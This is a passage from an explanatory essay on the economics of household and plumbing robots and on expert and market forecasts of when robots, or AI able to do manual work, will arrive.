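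Speed can improve much faster than any of this. Huxiu describes robots from Xingdong Era, the company whose robot peeled the orange, sorting parcels at a China Post centre in Shenzhen. The robots had handled about 600 parcels an hour in the company's tests in Beijing, but at first they managed only about 100 in Shenzhen, because the light was dim, the floor was full of soft bags and odd shapes, and the robots kept stopping or losing their connection. After about six months on site, they reached 1,200 an hour, as many as a skilled worker. No plausible fall in the price of a robot over six months could have cut the cost of sorting a parcel as much.

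Engineers achieved that improvement by adjusting the robots and training their models by day and watching them work at night, and the published figures don't include the engineers' wages. Huxiu found no company that had published the price, working hours, downtime, interventions and savings all for a single real project. Until one does, anyone who calculates an hourly cost has to combine numbers from different robots.

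### What a saved hour is worth at home

A family that buys a robot for chores is buying free time, so the useful measure is the cost per hour saved. Altman Solon's *Humanoid Home Robots* (2025) found that most US consumers were unwilling to pay over $5,000 for a robot. In the same survey, 54% expected a robot to save them six hours a week or less, and 61% would pay at most $14 for each hour saved.

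At six hours a week, NEO's $499 monthly subscription comes to about $19 per saved hour (499 × 12 ÷ 312), above that $14 limit. The robot would have to save a little over eight hours a week to bring the cost below $14. Buying looks better, at about $13 per saved hour if a $20,000 NEO lasted five years and needed no repairs. The purchase price equals 40 months of subscription, so subscribing partly insures against the robot breaking down early or disappointing its owner. Merritt (2026), in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, reports that subscribers must commit to only six months.

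Altman Solon calculates that six hours a week at $14 an hour is worth nearly $5,000 a year (it is $4,368), and remarks that this is also the most that people would pay for a robot. But the benefit recurs every year, while the price is paid once. Over five years, the saved hours would be worth almost $22,000, more than NEO costs. People who refuse to pay over $5,000 therefore want the savings to cover the price in about a year. They may be sensibly cautious about an unproven machine, or they may not have done the calculation. Only 15% said they were very or extremely familiar with such robots.

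An analysis in the newsletter *This Week in Robotic Learning #14*, based on how households use their time, is more optimistic. It values an hour at $19, using a 2020 study that randomly varied waiting times and prices to measure what people would pay to wait less. A typical household spends about 28 hours a week on chores. At $19 an hour, a $20,000 robot that lasts five years has to save about four of those hours a week to break even. If buyers want their money back in two and a half years, as the analysis assumes, the robot has to save about eight.

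The newsletter concludes that demand is ample but robots aren't yet capable enough. I'd put more weight on the surveys than it does, at least for the first few years. In a separate YouGov poll, about three-quarters of US adults said they would pay no more than $5,000, and a third would not spend $500. But robot makers don't need most people to buy one. About 5% of those surveyed by Altman Solon would pay $10,000 or more. If 5% of US households did so, they would buy over six million robots, roughly 60 times the 100,000 or so humanoids that China, by far the largest producer, may make in 2026.

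A slow household robot has to run for more hours than a fast one to do the same work, so it wears out sooner. Epoch AI argues that a robot could be five times slower than a person without losing its value, provided it works while the owner is out. That is right about the owner's time, but to save six hours a week at v × f = 0.2, the illustrative robot has to run for 30 hours a week, and it would use up its 6,000 operating hours in less than four years.

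Paying for remote help is a bigger problem. If experts supervised 20% of those 30 hours, they would spend six hours a week on one household. At $20 an hour, this comes to $520 a month, more than the $499 subscription. A company in 1X's position therefore needs robots that learn quickly or operators who work for much less.

### Robot cleaners for hire

Fortune (2025) compared buying a NEO with paying a human housekeeper, who charges around $170 to $220 a visit. With weekly visits, the housekeeper would cost as much as the $20,000 robot in under two years at the higher rate, or in about two and a quarter years at the lower rate. The comparison works only if NEO does everything the housekeeper does.

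Tau Robotics began sending humanoids into San Francisco homes in late July 2026 for $30 an hour, in a pilot open to 1,000 homes, according to Maule's *Have your say*. The robots vacuum, wipe counters, take out the trash and clear light clutter. PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco* adds that an adult has to stay home for the whole visit, which removes the advantage Epoch AI saw in a slow robot. Because customers pay for the robot's time, a robot that cleaned at half of human speed would cost $60 for the work a person does in an hour.

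Another company, Gatsby, charges a flat $150 per visit, whatever the size of the apartment. Geekspin's *The Jetsons future is here, robots will clean your home for $150* reports that Gatsby puts human cleaning in San Francisco at $150 to $300. A flat fee is a better deal for customers because the company bears the cost if the robot is slow. Remote operators can take over the harder parts, so neither company's price measures the cost of autonomous cleaning. The companies may also be accepting losses to gain experience and data.

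### What a plumbing call costs

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the median pay of plumbers, pipefitters and steamfitters at about $63,000 a year in May 2024, or roughly $30 an hour. The illustrative robot costs more, at $49 an hour. But a household pays a plumber for more than labor, because someone also has to travel to the house, take responsibility for the repair and pay for the damage if the kitchen floods.

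Suppose the sink job takes a plumber half an hour, plus half an hour of travel each way. A robot working at a quarter of human speed needs two hours at the sink. A driver earning $20 an hour brings the robot, helps it up the steps and supervises it. Both columns leave out profit and the cost of the van, the office and the new trap. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Cost per repair | Plumber | Robot with a driver |
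|---|---|---|
| Travel, one hour in total | $30 | $20 |
| Person's time at the house | $15 | $40 |
| Robot: purchase, maintenance, energy and computing | | $12 |
| Plumber's visit when the robot fails (one job in five) | | $9 |
| Extra flood damage (one $10,000 flood per 1,000 jobs) | | $10 |
| Total | $45 | $91 |

Using the robot costs twice as much as hiring the plumber, and most of that cost is the driver. Getting the robot itself for free would save only $7. If a self-driving van delivered a robot that could get to the kitchen by itself, and a remote supervisor watched it 20% of the time, the total would fall to $39, not counting the van's extra equipment. Progress in self-driving vans might therefore lower the cost of robot plumbing more than a cheaper robot would.

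Liability could easily become the largest item. The table is based on one extra flood per 1,000 repairs. At one per 100, flood damage would cost $100 per repair, more than twice the plumber's wages for the visit. An insurer with no record of robot repairs would probably charge for the risk of the higher rate.

Licensing affects the cost of supervision. Most US states license plumbers, and a robot company would probably need a licensed plumber to take responsibility for the work. If the rules let one plumber at $30 an hour oversee ten robots, supervision would cost $3 per robot-hour, and the illustrative total of $49 would fall to about $44. If a plumber had to watch each robot constantly, the total would rise to $179, and it would probably be cheaper to have the plumber do the repair.

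Few households would buy a robot just for plumbing, since it would make more sense to hire one. Someone who needs one repair a year would get five repairs out of a $20,000 robot in five years, at $4,000 each. A company could spread the same price over 3,000 two-hour repairs, at less than $7 each.

If a household already owned a robot for laundry and dishes, and the maker added plumbing to its software, the sink job would cost about $20 in running costs and supervision, with no travel. This is probably the best economic argument for a general-purpose home robot, since the chores would justify buying the machine and rare jobs would cost very little extra. The owner and the maker would still have to agree on who pays for the damage if the robot causes a flood.

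### Cheaper machines and easier pipes

A humanoid may be the wrong machine for most of this work, and Cotra and Lee also disagreed about this in their debate. Lee argued that for most tasks, a simpler robot already exists that does 90% of the job and is cheaper, more durable and easier to repair. It doesn't need legs, he said, because a person can bring it a box of parts. Cotra replied that specialised machines automate the easier tasks first, as calculators and chess programs did for mental work, and that the harder physical tasks will need general-purpose robots.

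Some investors are backing Lee's view. *Physical AI: The Economics of Putting Robots to Work*, an investment analysis by Chamath Palihapitiya, describes Atoms, an industrial AI company founded by Travis Kalanick that raised $1.7 billion in 2026. Kalanick thinks humanoids suit "low-scale tasks in human environments" and that industry needs machines built for one job. Epoch AI likewise finds that the humanoid shape is rarely the best one in industry. Plumbing is a low-scale task in a human environment, so Kalanick's view implies that humanoids suit it.

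At home, narrow machines have sold far better than general ones. Robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers are already a $10 billion market. *This Week in Robotic Learning #14* argues for a robot that mostly picks things up and puts them away, priced at $5,000 to $8,000. A household spends about five and a half hours a week on such tasks. If the robot saved only two of those hours each week, it would pay back a $5,000 price in two and a half years. Even narrow machines can spread slowly, though. Robot vacuums took about 20 years to reach 13% of homes.

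The cheapest way to fix a leaking trap may be for a person to follow an AI's instructions, without a robot. A householder who did this for an hour and a half would spend about $28 worth of time at $19 an hour. Lee extended the idea to a whole society's physical work. He thought AI could direct people wearing cameras and earpieces to do this work a decade or more before robots could do it all at a reasonable cost, though he hoped people wouldn't put up with being directed this way.

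Builders could also make the job easier. The standard traps and snap connectors mentioned earlier would have no threads to cross, and a new house could have a sensor on the cupboard floor and a shut-off valve that a robot could operate electronically. Those changes would remove several of the steps that require touch, and a fairly simple arm on wheels might do the rest.

This would help little with existing houses. The United States adds roughly one new home a year for every hundred it has, so most sinks will be old ones for decades. Refitting an old sink requires a plumber's visit, which the robot was supposed to replace, though the plumber could do it during a repair needed anyway. Old houses also have narrow doors, steps and cluttered floors. Chen Cong writes that in most Chinese homes the narrowest gap between the wardrobe and the bed is 60 centimetres. A machine that has to fit through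 the same gaps and reach the same places as a person will probably need roughly a person's width and reach. Whether it also needs legs depends mainly on the stairs.

### Whether the obstacle is price or skill

*What work can robots do?* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, finds that robots can perform about three-quarters of physical tasks in the US, making up 34% of all working hours, though mostly in limited settings. It finds that they are cost-competitive for just 0.3% of job tasks.

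Part of the gap comes from the work around a task. Choi (2026), in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*, gives the example of welding. A robot with a camera can weld, but automating the rest of the welder's job, such as moving large parts, climbing ladders and checking quality, would cost about five times as much as employing a person. The sink job is similar, since turning the nuts takes only a few minutes of the visit.

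Anthropic estimates that the cost-competitive share will take 40 years to reach 10% if robot prices keep falling at their past rate. Choi puts that rate at about 3% a year, which adds up to a fall of about 70% over 40 years. Humanoid prices may fall much faster. Bank of America's forecast for the cost of parts implies a fall of about 13% a year, and at that rate a 70% fall would take between eight and nine years. Installation and supervision costs may fall more slowly than the cost of parts, so the total could take well over nine years to fall that far even if the bank is right.

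Cost seems to be the only reason robots don't do many jobs, but Anthropic names general repair work as an exception, because today's robots can do little of it even in highly controlled environments. If price were the only obstacle to robot plumbers, a laboratory could pay for one very expensive repair and film it. None of the trials described earlier included an autonomous robot replacing a trap.

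Skill and cost are also hard to separate, because three terms in the formula depend mostly on skill. If the illustrative $20,000 robot worked at human speed, finished every job and needed no supervisor, a human-equivalent hour would cost under $6. Even if the robot cost $200,000, that hour would cost about $36, not far above a plumber's median wage before benefits. A robot that costs $49 an hour because it is slow and needs supervision is expensive because it lacks skill, though its slowness may come from its motors and hands as well as its AI.

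The absence of robot plumbers from the market is therefore very weak evidence about AGI. The earlier example started with a 15% chance that AGI exists, under the definition that includes manual work. Suppose that cost kept 99 out of 100 capable robots off the market, roughly the ratio between Anthropic's 34% and 0.3%. Seeing no robot plumbers for hire would lower the chance from 15% to about 14.9%. Seeing a robot fail a test where cost didn't matter would lower it to about 1%.

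## When experts and forecasters expect robots to do such work

Forecasts of when robots will do a plumber's work, or all human work, range from the 2030s to the next century. These dates conflict less than they seem to, because the forecasters were predicting different kinds of events. Some predicted a demonstration, in which a robot does the work at least once or a laboratory could build one that does. Others predicted a product that people can buy, or wide use, with robots doing the work almost everywhere. Nobody seems to have published a forecast for the sink job, so this section uses forecasts on the most similar questions.

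### What AI researchers expected in 2023

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published in one of six leading AI venues, none of which specialises in robotics. Each respondent estimated when four of the survey's 39 tasks would become feasible. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-funded laboratories could, within a year, build a system to do it if it chose to, so the estimates are close to forecasts of a demonstration.

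For folding laundry, the combined answers gave at least a 50% chance within ten years, or by 2033. The researchers expected physically installing the electrical wiring in a new home to take longer. VentureBeat reports their estimate as 17 years, or about 2040. Wiring is probably the closest task in the survey to plumbing. It is a much bigger job than changing a trap, but a new house has open walls, unused parts and a plan to follow, all of which are missing in the cupboard under an old sink.

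Other respondents estimated when machines would be able to do everything. "High-level machine intelligence" would exist when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. "Full automation of labor" meant that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and the forecast was a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, so neither forecast is about wide use. Both definitions require machines to be cheaper than human workers, so the illustrative robot that cost $91 per sink repair, compared with $45 for a plumber, would not meet either.

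Forecasts about all tasks or all occupations include plumbing. Anyone who gives machines a 50% chance of doing everything by 2047 must give them at least a 50% chance of doing plumbing by then, and could consistently give them 95%. We can therefore use a forecast about all work to estimate roughly how late robot plumbing might arrive, but not how early.

The gap between 2047 and 2116 is hard to explain, since a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. Grace and colleagues don't know the reason, and they found gaps of more than sixty years in their 2016 and 2022 surveys too. The order of the questions may explain it. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then had to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of such a job may well choose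 a later date.

The forecasts also depended on how respondents were asked to answer. Half gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of machine intelligence, and their 50% point was 17 years away. The other half gave the chances for fixed years, and their 50% point was 34 years away. The researchers also expected AI to take 27 years, until 2050, to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, which is three years after they expected machines to be able to do every task. Different people answered the two questions, but forecasts this inconsistent can't be precise to within a few years.

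The date of 2116 also depends on the statistical method. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts have to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement. Grace and colleagues averaged the curves. If 45 of 100 respondents were certain of 2050 and 55 were certain of 2150, the average would reach 50% in 2150, but if six of the 55 switched to 2050, it would reach 50% in 2050. Respondents who gave chances for fixed years also usually looked no further than 50 years ahead, so their curves are extrapolated by the time they reach 2116. The date is better read as a sign that many researchers expect some jobs to resist automation for a very long time.

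### Chores by 2030

In 2020 and 2021, researchers in the UK and Japan asked 65 experts what percentage of the time people spend on each household task could be automated in five and in ten years. In the results, published in 2023, the experts estimated on average that 39% of the time spent on all housework could be automated in ten years. For washing dishes, the estimate was 47%.

Those ten years end in 2030 or 2031, but it will be hard to tell whether the experts were right. Automating 47% of dishwashing time could mean that a robot does about half of the work in every home, or all of it in about half of homes. Some housework can also be automated without a robot, as when software saves shopping time by ordering the groceries. The 39% is therefore a forecast of hours saved, and we can't use it to predict when robots will have useful hands.

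A March 2026 survey about the economy also covered robots. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) described three scenarios for 2030 to economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public.

| Scenario for 2030 | What robots can do | What software can do |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Half of freelance programming jobs that take a person a day |
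| Moderate | Wash dishes as quickly as people | Almost all such jobs that take five days |
| Rapid | Help in any home or factory in the world | Surpass all freelance programmers |

The average economist gave a 61.4% chance to the moderate and rapid scenarios combined. Each scenario covers research, programming and creative work as well as robots, and Karger and colleagues told respondents to choose whichever fitted best on balance. Someone who expected excellent software but clumsy robots might have chosen "rapid" because of the software, so the 61.4% should not be read as the chance that robots will wash dishes at human speed by 2030.

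Even the slow scenario is quite demanding, because a capability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Respondents who thought no robot would unload a dishwasher that well by 2030 had no scenario that matched their view.

Robots in recent home tests fall well short of human reliability. Figure reports that its robots completed 56% of whole tasks in 30 unfamiliar homes, according to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026). The company ran the evaluation itself, though it counted any run that needed a safety intervention as a failure. Few other success rates in new homes have been published. The moderate scenario requires much improvement in four years, and the rapid scenario requires that improvement to extend to any home on Earth.

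### A panel that leaves out physical work

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of the survey round held from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

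LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every "primarily non-physical occupation". The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour. This definition does not depend on whether robots can do plumbing. LEAP covered robotics in a separate wave.

Panel members estimated the chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, rather than directly forecasting when it would exist. They also gave the year in which they expected this agreement, if it happened. Experts gave a median chance of 80% and a median year of 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

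The 2050 date applies only if the panel reaches agreement this century. On that condition, experts put the chance at 50% before 2050 and 75% before 2065. With an 80% chance of agreement this century, the overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8), around 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines medians that may come from different people.

LEAP's forecast of 2050 leaves out physical work and allows AI to cost five times as much as a person. Both conditions should make the date earlier, yet it is later than the 2047 that researchers gave in 2023 for AI that can do every task, including physical ones, at less than human cost. The forecasts came from different groups, and a panel may take years to agree that AGI exists. So we can't treat the difference between a forecast that excludes physical work and one that includes it as the time robots need.

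In one forecast about machines working in the physical world, the panel predicted that driverless cars will provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by 2030 (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Members of the public expected 12%. The technology for these trips already works, so both figures are mostly estimates of how fast companies can expand.

### Betting on a robot plumber

The most direct forecast comes from Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. In late February 2026, traders in its market *Will a robot be created that can fully substitute for a plumber* gave a 65% chance of this happening before 1 January 2040.

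If the chance were the same every year, a 65% chance by 2040 would imply a 50% chance by about the spring of 2035. If no robot could qualify before 2030, the 50% date would move to the second half of 2036. Both dates are earlier than 2040, the researchers' date for wiring a house.

The requirements for the robot go far beyond the sink job. It has to:

- climb ladders and get into confined spaces
- solder, cut and thread pipe, and test it under pressure
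- repair burst pipes, blocked drains, toilets, water heaters and gas lines
- install whole water and drainage systems
- understand a client's gestures and give accurate estimates of cost and time
- cope with unfamiliar systems and changes of plan

At least two independent organisations must confirm the results, and the robot must have done real jobs about as well and as efficiently as human plumbers. The sink job is roughly one item on this list. The market could still resolve to "no" if robots changed traps across the country but couldn't fit a boiler.

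In other ways the market's requirements are loose. The demonstration would be very demanding, but one well-documented robot would be enough, at any price and even if nobody else could hire it. The rules don't specify whether a team of robots would count, or whether the work must include renovations and commercial buildings. Traders asked about both, and the market's creator will decide such cases.

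Another trader suggested "Arbitrage with all the AGI markets", which means betting on the assumption that robot plumbers and AGI will arrive together. If many traders do this, the 65% is partly a forecast of AGI, so using it as evidence that plumbing is a good sign of AGI would be circular.

Metaculus forecasters have considered a cheaper robot that needs less skill. As of July 2026, 112 forecasters on the question *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning* gave a 74% chance that a robot able to learn new tasks from video would sell for under $20,000 before 2030. Unitree's G1 already costs $13,500 and NEO costs $20,000, just over the limit, so the uncertainty is mainly about learning. A robot that watched a video and then wiped a table might qualify, even if it failed half the time. Metaculus lists the need for teleoperation in learning complex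 tasks among the reasons for doubt.

Metaculus also has a well-known question on AGI that includes manual work. A single system must pass a two-hour Turing test, do very well on a broad academic exam and on programming problems, and assemble a detailed scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions. It only has to assemble the model successfully once. In December 2024, forecasters gave a 50% chance that a system would meet these criteria by 2031.

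Meeting all of these conditions would not make a system a plumber. A model kit has clean, new parts that are known to fit, and instructions for joining them in order. The robot works on a table in good light and can start again if it drops a piece. The sink job requires finding the fault and choosing a part, and a mistake can flood the kitchen. Assembling the model car tests fine finger work, which the 12 steps of the sink job also need, but a system could pass with almost no ability to transfer skills to other tasks if its makers had trained it on the same kit.

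### Ten steps to 2043

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders made the best-known pessimistic forecast in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), their entry in a forecasting essay contest. Their threshold is AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at or below human cost, which they set at $25 an hour. Their forecast prompted Newman to list the ten things people might mean by the arrival of AGI.

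Allyn-Feuer and Sanders divided the path into ten steps. They estimated the chance of each by 2043, assuming that the earlier ones had succeeded.

| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| Invent the algorithms for AGI | 60% |
| Invent a way for it to learn faster than people | 40% |
| Run it for less than $25 per human-equivalent hour | 16% |
| Invent cheap, good robots and produce them at scale | 60% |
| Greatly expand the production of chips and power | 46% |
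| Avoid derailment by regulation | 70% |
| Avoid delays caused by AI itself | 90% |
| Avoid derailment by war | 70% |
| Avoid derailment by pandemics | 90% |
| Avoid derailment by severe depressions | 95% |

Multiplying the ten numbers gives 0.4%.

This low figure owes more to doubts about cheap computing than to doubts about robots. If cheap robots were certain, the total would rise only to 0.7%, compared with 2.5% if cheap computing were certain. Despite its pessimism, the paper rates it more likely than not that, once cheap AGI existed, good robots would be in mass production by 2043. The low total is therefore not evidence that robot plumbers are generations away.

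A long chain of steps has a low overall probability even when each step seems likely. Ten steps at 80% each multiply to 11%. The method is sound if each estimate assumes that all the earlier steps have succeeded, but a world where they have is hard to imagine. If AI could already do any engineer's thinking for less than $25 an hour, it could help design the robots, run the factories and build the power plants. The estimates of 60% and 46% may not allow enough for this help.

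The 16% estimate for cheap computing is probably the most outdated. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that nearly all groups of forecasters had underestimated how fast AI software would improve over the previous 18 months. More capable software can do the same work with less computing, though his finding does not directly concern the price of computing.

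### Cotra, Lee and the lunch robots

Cotra and Lee disagreed about whether bodies or brains hold robots back, and also about how soon "self-sufficient AI" would arrive. This means AI and machines that could keep themselves running and growing if every person died. They would have to run the mines, chip factories and power plants, and repair whatever broke. Cotra thought this more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median estimate was 50 years, with less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a 10–20% chance that it would never happen.

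Self-sufficiency is much harder than plumbing. Power plants are full of pipes and valves, so the machines would need a plumber's skills and many others. If self-sufficiency comes through humanoid robots, Cotra's forecast implies that robots will probably have those skills within ten years. But she gives part of her probability to a route that could work without robots capable of plumbing, in which a superintelligent AI in a data centre designs tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves.

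Lee's main evidence is Starship's delivery robot, which he once expected to see everywhere soon. He saw it at George Mason University, where it carried lunches along the sidewalk at four miles an hour. The company has since grown a lot, but its robots still aren't everywhere.

He wasn't sure exactly why, but guessed it was a mixture of the engineering needed to make the robots more reliable and easier to repair, the human labour needed to maintain them, and low profit margins. These factors are mostly the same as the terms in the cost formula for household robots. A delivery robot has no hands and carries its load over fairly predictable ground, so a robot plumber would probably have more trouble with all of these factors.

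Lee's second reason for caution was the experience with self-driving cars. Ten years earlier, the software at Waymo, Google's sister company for driverless cars, handled 99% of situations correctly, but people found it very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%. Waymo now has a working product but still needs years to expand. For humanoids, Lee expected 10 to 20 years between a working prototype with human abilities and 100 million or more affordable, repairable robots.

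Brooks is even more cautious about widespread use. He writes that technologies that reshaped the economy, such as household electricity, air travel and container shipping, each took more than 50 years of continuous deployment at scale. That is a fair reason to doubt that humanoids will replace most manual workers within a few years of a breakthrough. It has little bearing on the sink job, because a city could have a few hundred robot plumbers long before robots reshaped the economy.

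Cotra and Lee agreed on much of the evidence that would change their minds. Cotra would move her dates later if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next few years. Lee would move his earlier if the number of humanoids rose quickly and they became cheaper and easier to repair, even if their hands remained poor. Worldwide shipments of humanoids nearly quadrupled in a year. But few of those robots do a worker's job, and nobody has published good figures on repairs, so Lee could reasonably wait before changing his forecast.

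### What robot makers predict

Robot makers and their investors tend to give earlier dates. They also have a financial interest in doing so, since a forecast of two years attracts deposits and investment that a forecast of twenty years would not.

In January 2026, The Robot Report (2026) noted that 1X expected to ship its first robots to US homes that year. An assessment in *MIT Technology Review*, cited by *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, found that 1X's robot, NEO, needed a remote operator for most tasks. The prediction was only about delivery, so a first shipment as late as December would make it true even if NEO could do little by itself.

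Tesla announced plans to produce 5,000 Optimus robots in 2025, according to *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025). The paper contrasts such plans with the views of analysts and researchers who thought meaningful use of humanoids in workplaces and public spaces might still be a decade away, around 2035. Musk now aims to deliver Optimus to customers in late 2027.

Some people in the industry are more cautious. *The $15 billion bet* (Buntz, 2025) quotes one who believed that many homes would have a humanoid, "but probably not until 2030". Even 2030 is very soon for a product that had reached no confirmed customers a year after Buntz wrote.

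The largest numbers are for 2040 and later. *MetaTrend Robotics* (2024), a promotional report, quotes the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla as saying that there could be a billion two-legged robots by 2040. If about 75,000 humanoids exist at the end of 2026, the number would have to double almost every year to reach that total. It has grown faster than that recently, but from a tiny base, and the supply of gears alone would make such growth difficult to sustain for long. Khosla said only that this could happen, whereas Bank of America forecasts three billion humanoids by 2060. Fortune (2026) reports that the bank acknowledges technical, regulatory and economic hurdles that no forecast can fully model.

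### How earlier forecasts turned out

In the first AI Impacts survey, in 2016, researchers expected that it would be feasible in about six years, or around 2022, for a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as the median employee of a clothing shop. In February 2026, the best robot in Epoch AI's review still took about five times as long as a person to fold simple items. The forecast was therefore probably at least four years too early, though a well-funded laboratory might have been able to build a faster robot and not tried.

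As with laundry, the researchers' expected dates for 15 of 18 tasks in the 2016 survey had moved later by the surveys of 2022 and 2023. But between 2022 and 2023, the year in which ChatGPT became famous, expected dates moved earlier for 21 of 32 tasks.

Mathematics is the opposite case. According to Todd, more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. By October, it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had put the chance of this by the end of 2027 at 7%.

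| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2016: fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | About 2022 | Still about five times too slow in February 2026 |
| Lee, about six years before the debate: delivery robots everywhere | Soon | More of them, but not everywhere |
| 1X: a few hundred to a few thousand homes | End of 2025 | No confirmed customer by the end of November 2026 |
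| Holson, September 2025: robots do nearly all of 15 chores | Up to 18 months | Three months |
| AI researchers, December 2024: solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |

The researchers of 2023 may have had the order wrong when they expected AI to wire a house about ten years before it solved a Millennium Prize problem. AI now seems to have solved one, while no robot in the trials described earlier has wired a house. Even people who know Moravec's paradox well can underestimate it when they have to give dates.

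Forecasters have therefore tended to predict that software advances would come later than they did and that robots would do physical work sooner than they have. Holson's chores are the exception. Robots completed them sooner than he expected, perhaps because each chore was a demonstration that needed only one good video. The forecasts that were too early required robots to work at human speed, serve paying customers or be deployed in large fleets.

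Robot skills may now improve at a pace closer to that of software. In language modelling, adapting a broadly trained model eventually worked better than training one from scratch for each task. Epoch AI sees early evidence that the same is becoming true of robot manipulation, and reports that every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks now starts from a broadly trained model. If so, the slow progress from 2016 to 2023 may be a poor guide to the next demonstrations. It remains a better guide to reliability, repairs and factory output, which a new model can't quickly improve.

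Some companies' predictions should be discounted more than others'. Todd found that the heads of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic about software, and that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. Robot makers' limited record looks worse, judging by 1X's missed target for 2025.

### Demonstration, product or wide use

The table puts the main forecasts side by side.

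| Forecast | What would have to happen | Chance or date |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023: wiring a new home | A top laboratory could build the machine within a year | 50% by about 2040 |
| Manifold, February 2026: a full plumber | One robot shows all of a plumber's skills, including on real jobs | 65% before 2040 |
| Metaculus, July 2026: a robot that learns from video | Somebody sells it for under $20,000 | 74% before 2030 |
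| Grace and colleagues, 2023: every task | Machines could do it better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023: every occupation | Machines could do it better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2116 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023: nearly all valuable work | AI and robots do it on a large scale for $25 an hour or less | 0.4% by 2043 |
| Cotra: self-sufficient AI | Machines run and extend the whole supply chain | Over 50% within ten years |
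| Lee: self-sufficient AI | The same | Median of 50 years |

The product forecast has the earliest date, even though a product normally comes after a demonstration. That product requires far less skill than a plumber has. The forecasts in this table differ in how much the robot must be able to do and in how widely it must be used, so the dates reflect both.

Comparing one forecaster's estimates for the same robot gives a cleaner measure of how long wide use takes to follow a demonstration. Lee put 10 to 20 years between a prototype with human abilities and very large numbers of affordable robots. Denain and Rivière estimate a shorter delay to a lower target, with factories making 5–10 million humanoids a year about three years after the software is ready. On these estimates, wide use would follow a demonstration by anywhere from a few years to two decades.

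Whether a forecast is about a demonstration or wide use makes a large difference, but it explains only part of the spread. Cotra and Lee forecast exactly the same event, and their dates were about 40 years apart. Changing "tasks" to "occupations" moved the researchers' date by 69 years, and changing how they gave their answers moved it by 17, though all the questions were about feasibility. Genuine disagreement and the wording of questions therefore matter at least as much.

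Forecasters could reduce the confusion by giving three dates for one small job, such as replacing the trap under a sink. They could estimate when a robot will first do it by itself in an unfamiliar house, in one uncut video; when a robot will do it in 90 of 100 randomly chosen houses, with a licensed plumber checking the joints; and when a household in most towns will be able to hire one for less than a plumber charges. Someone who gave 2028, 2034 and 2045 would be optimistic about AI but pessimistic about its commercial use. Today, that person might answer "2028" to one survey and "2045" to another, and readers would think that two experts disagreed.
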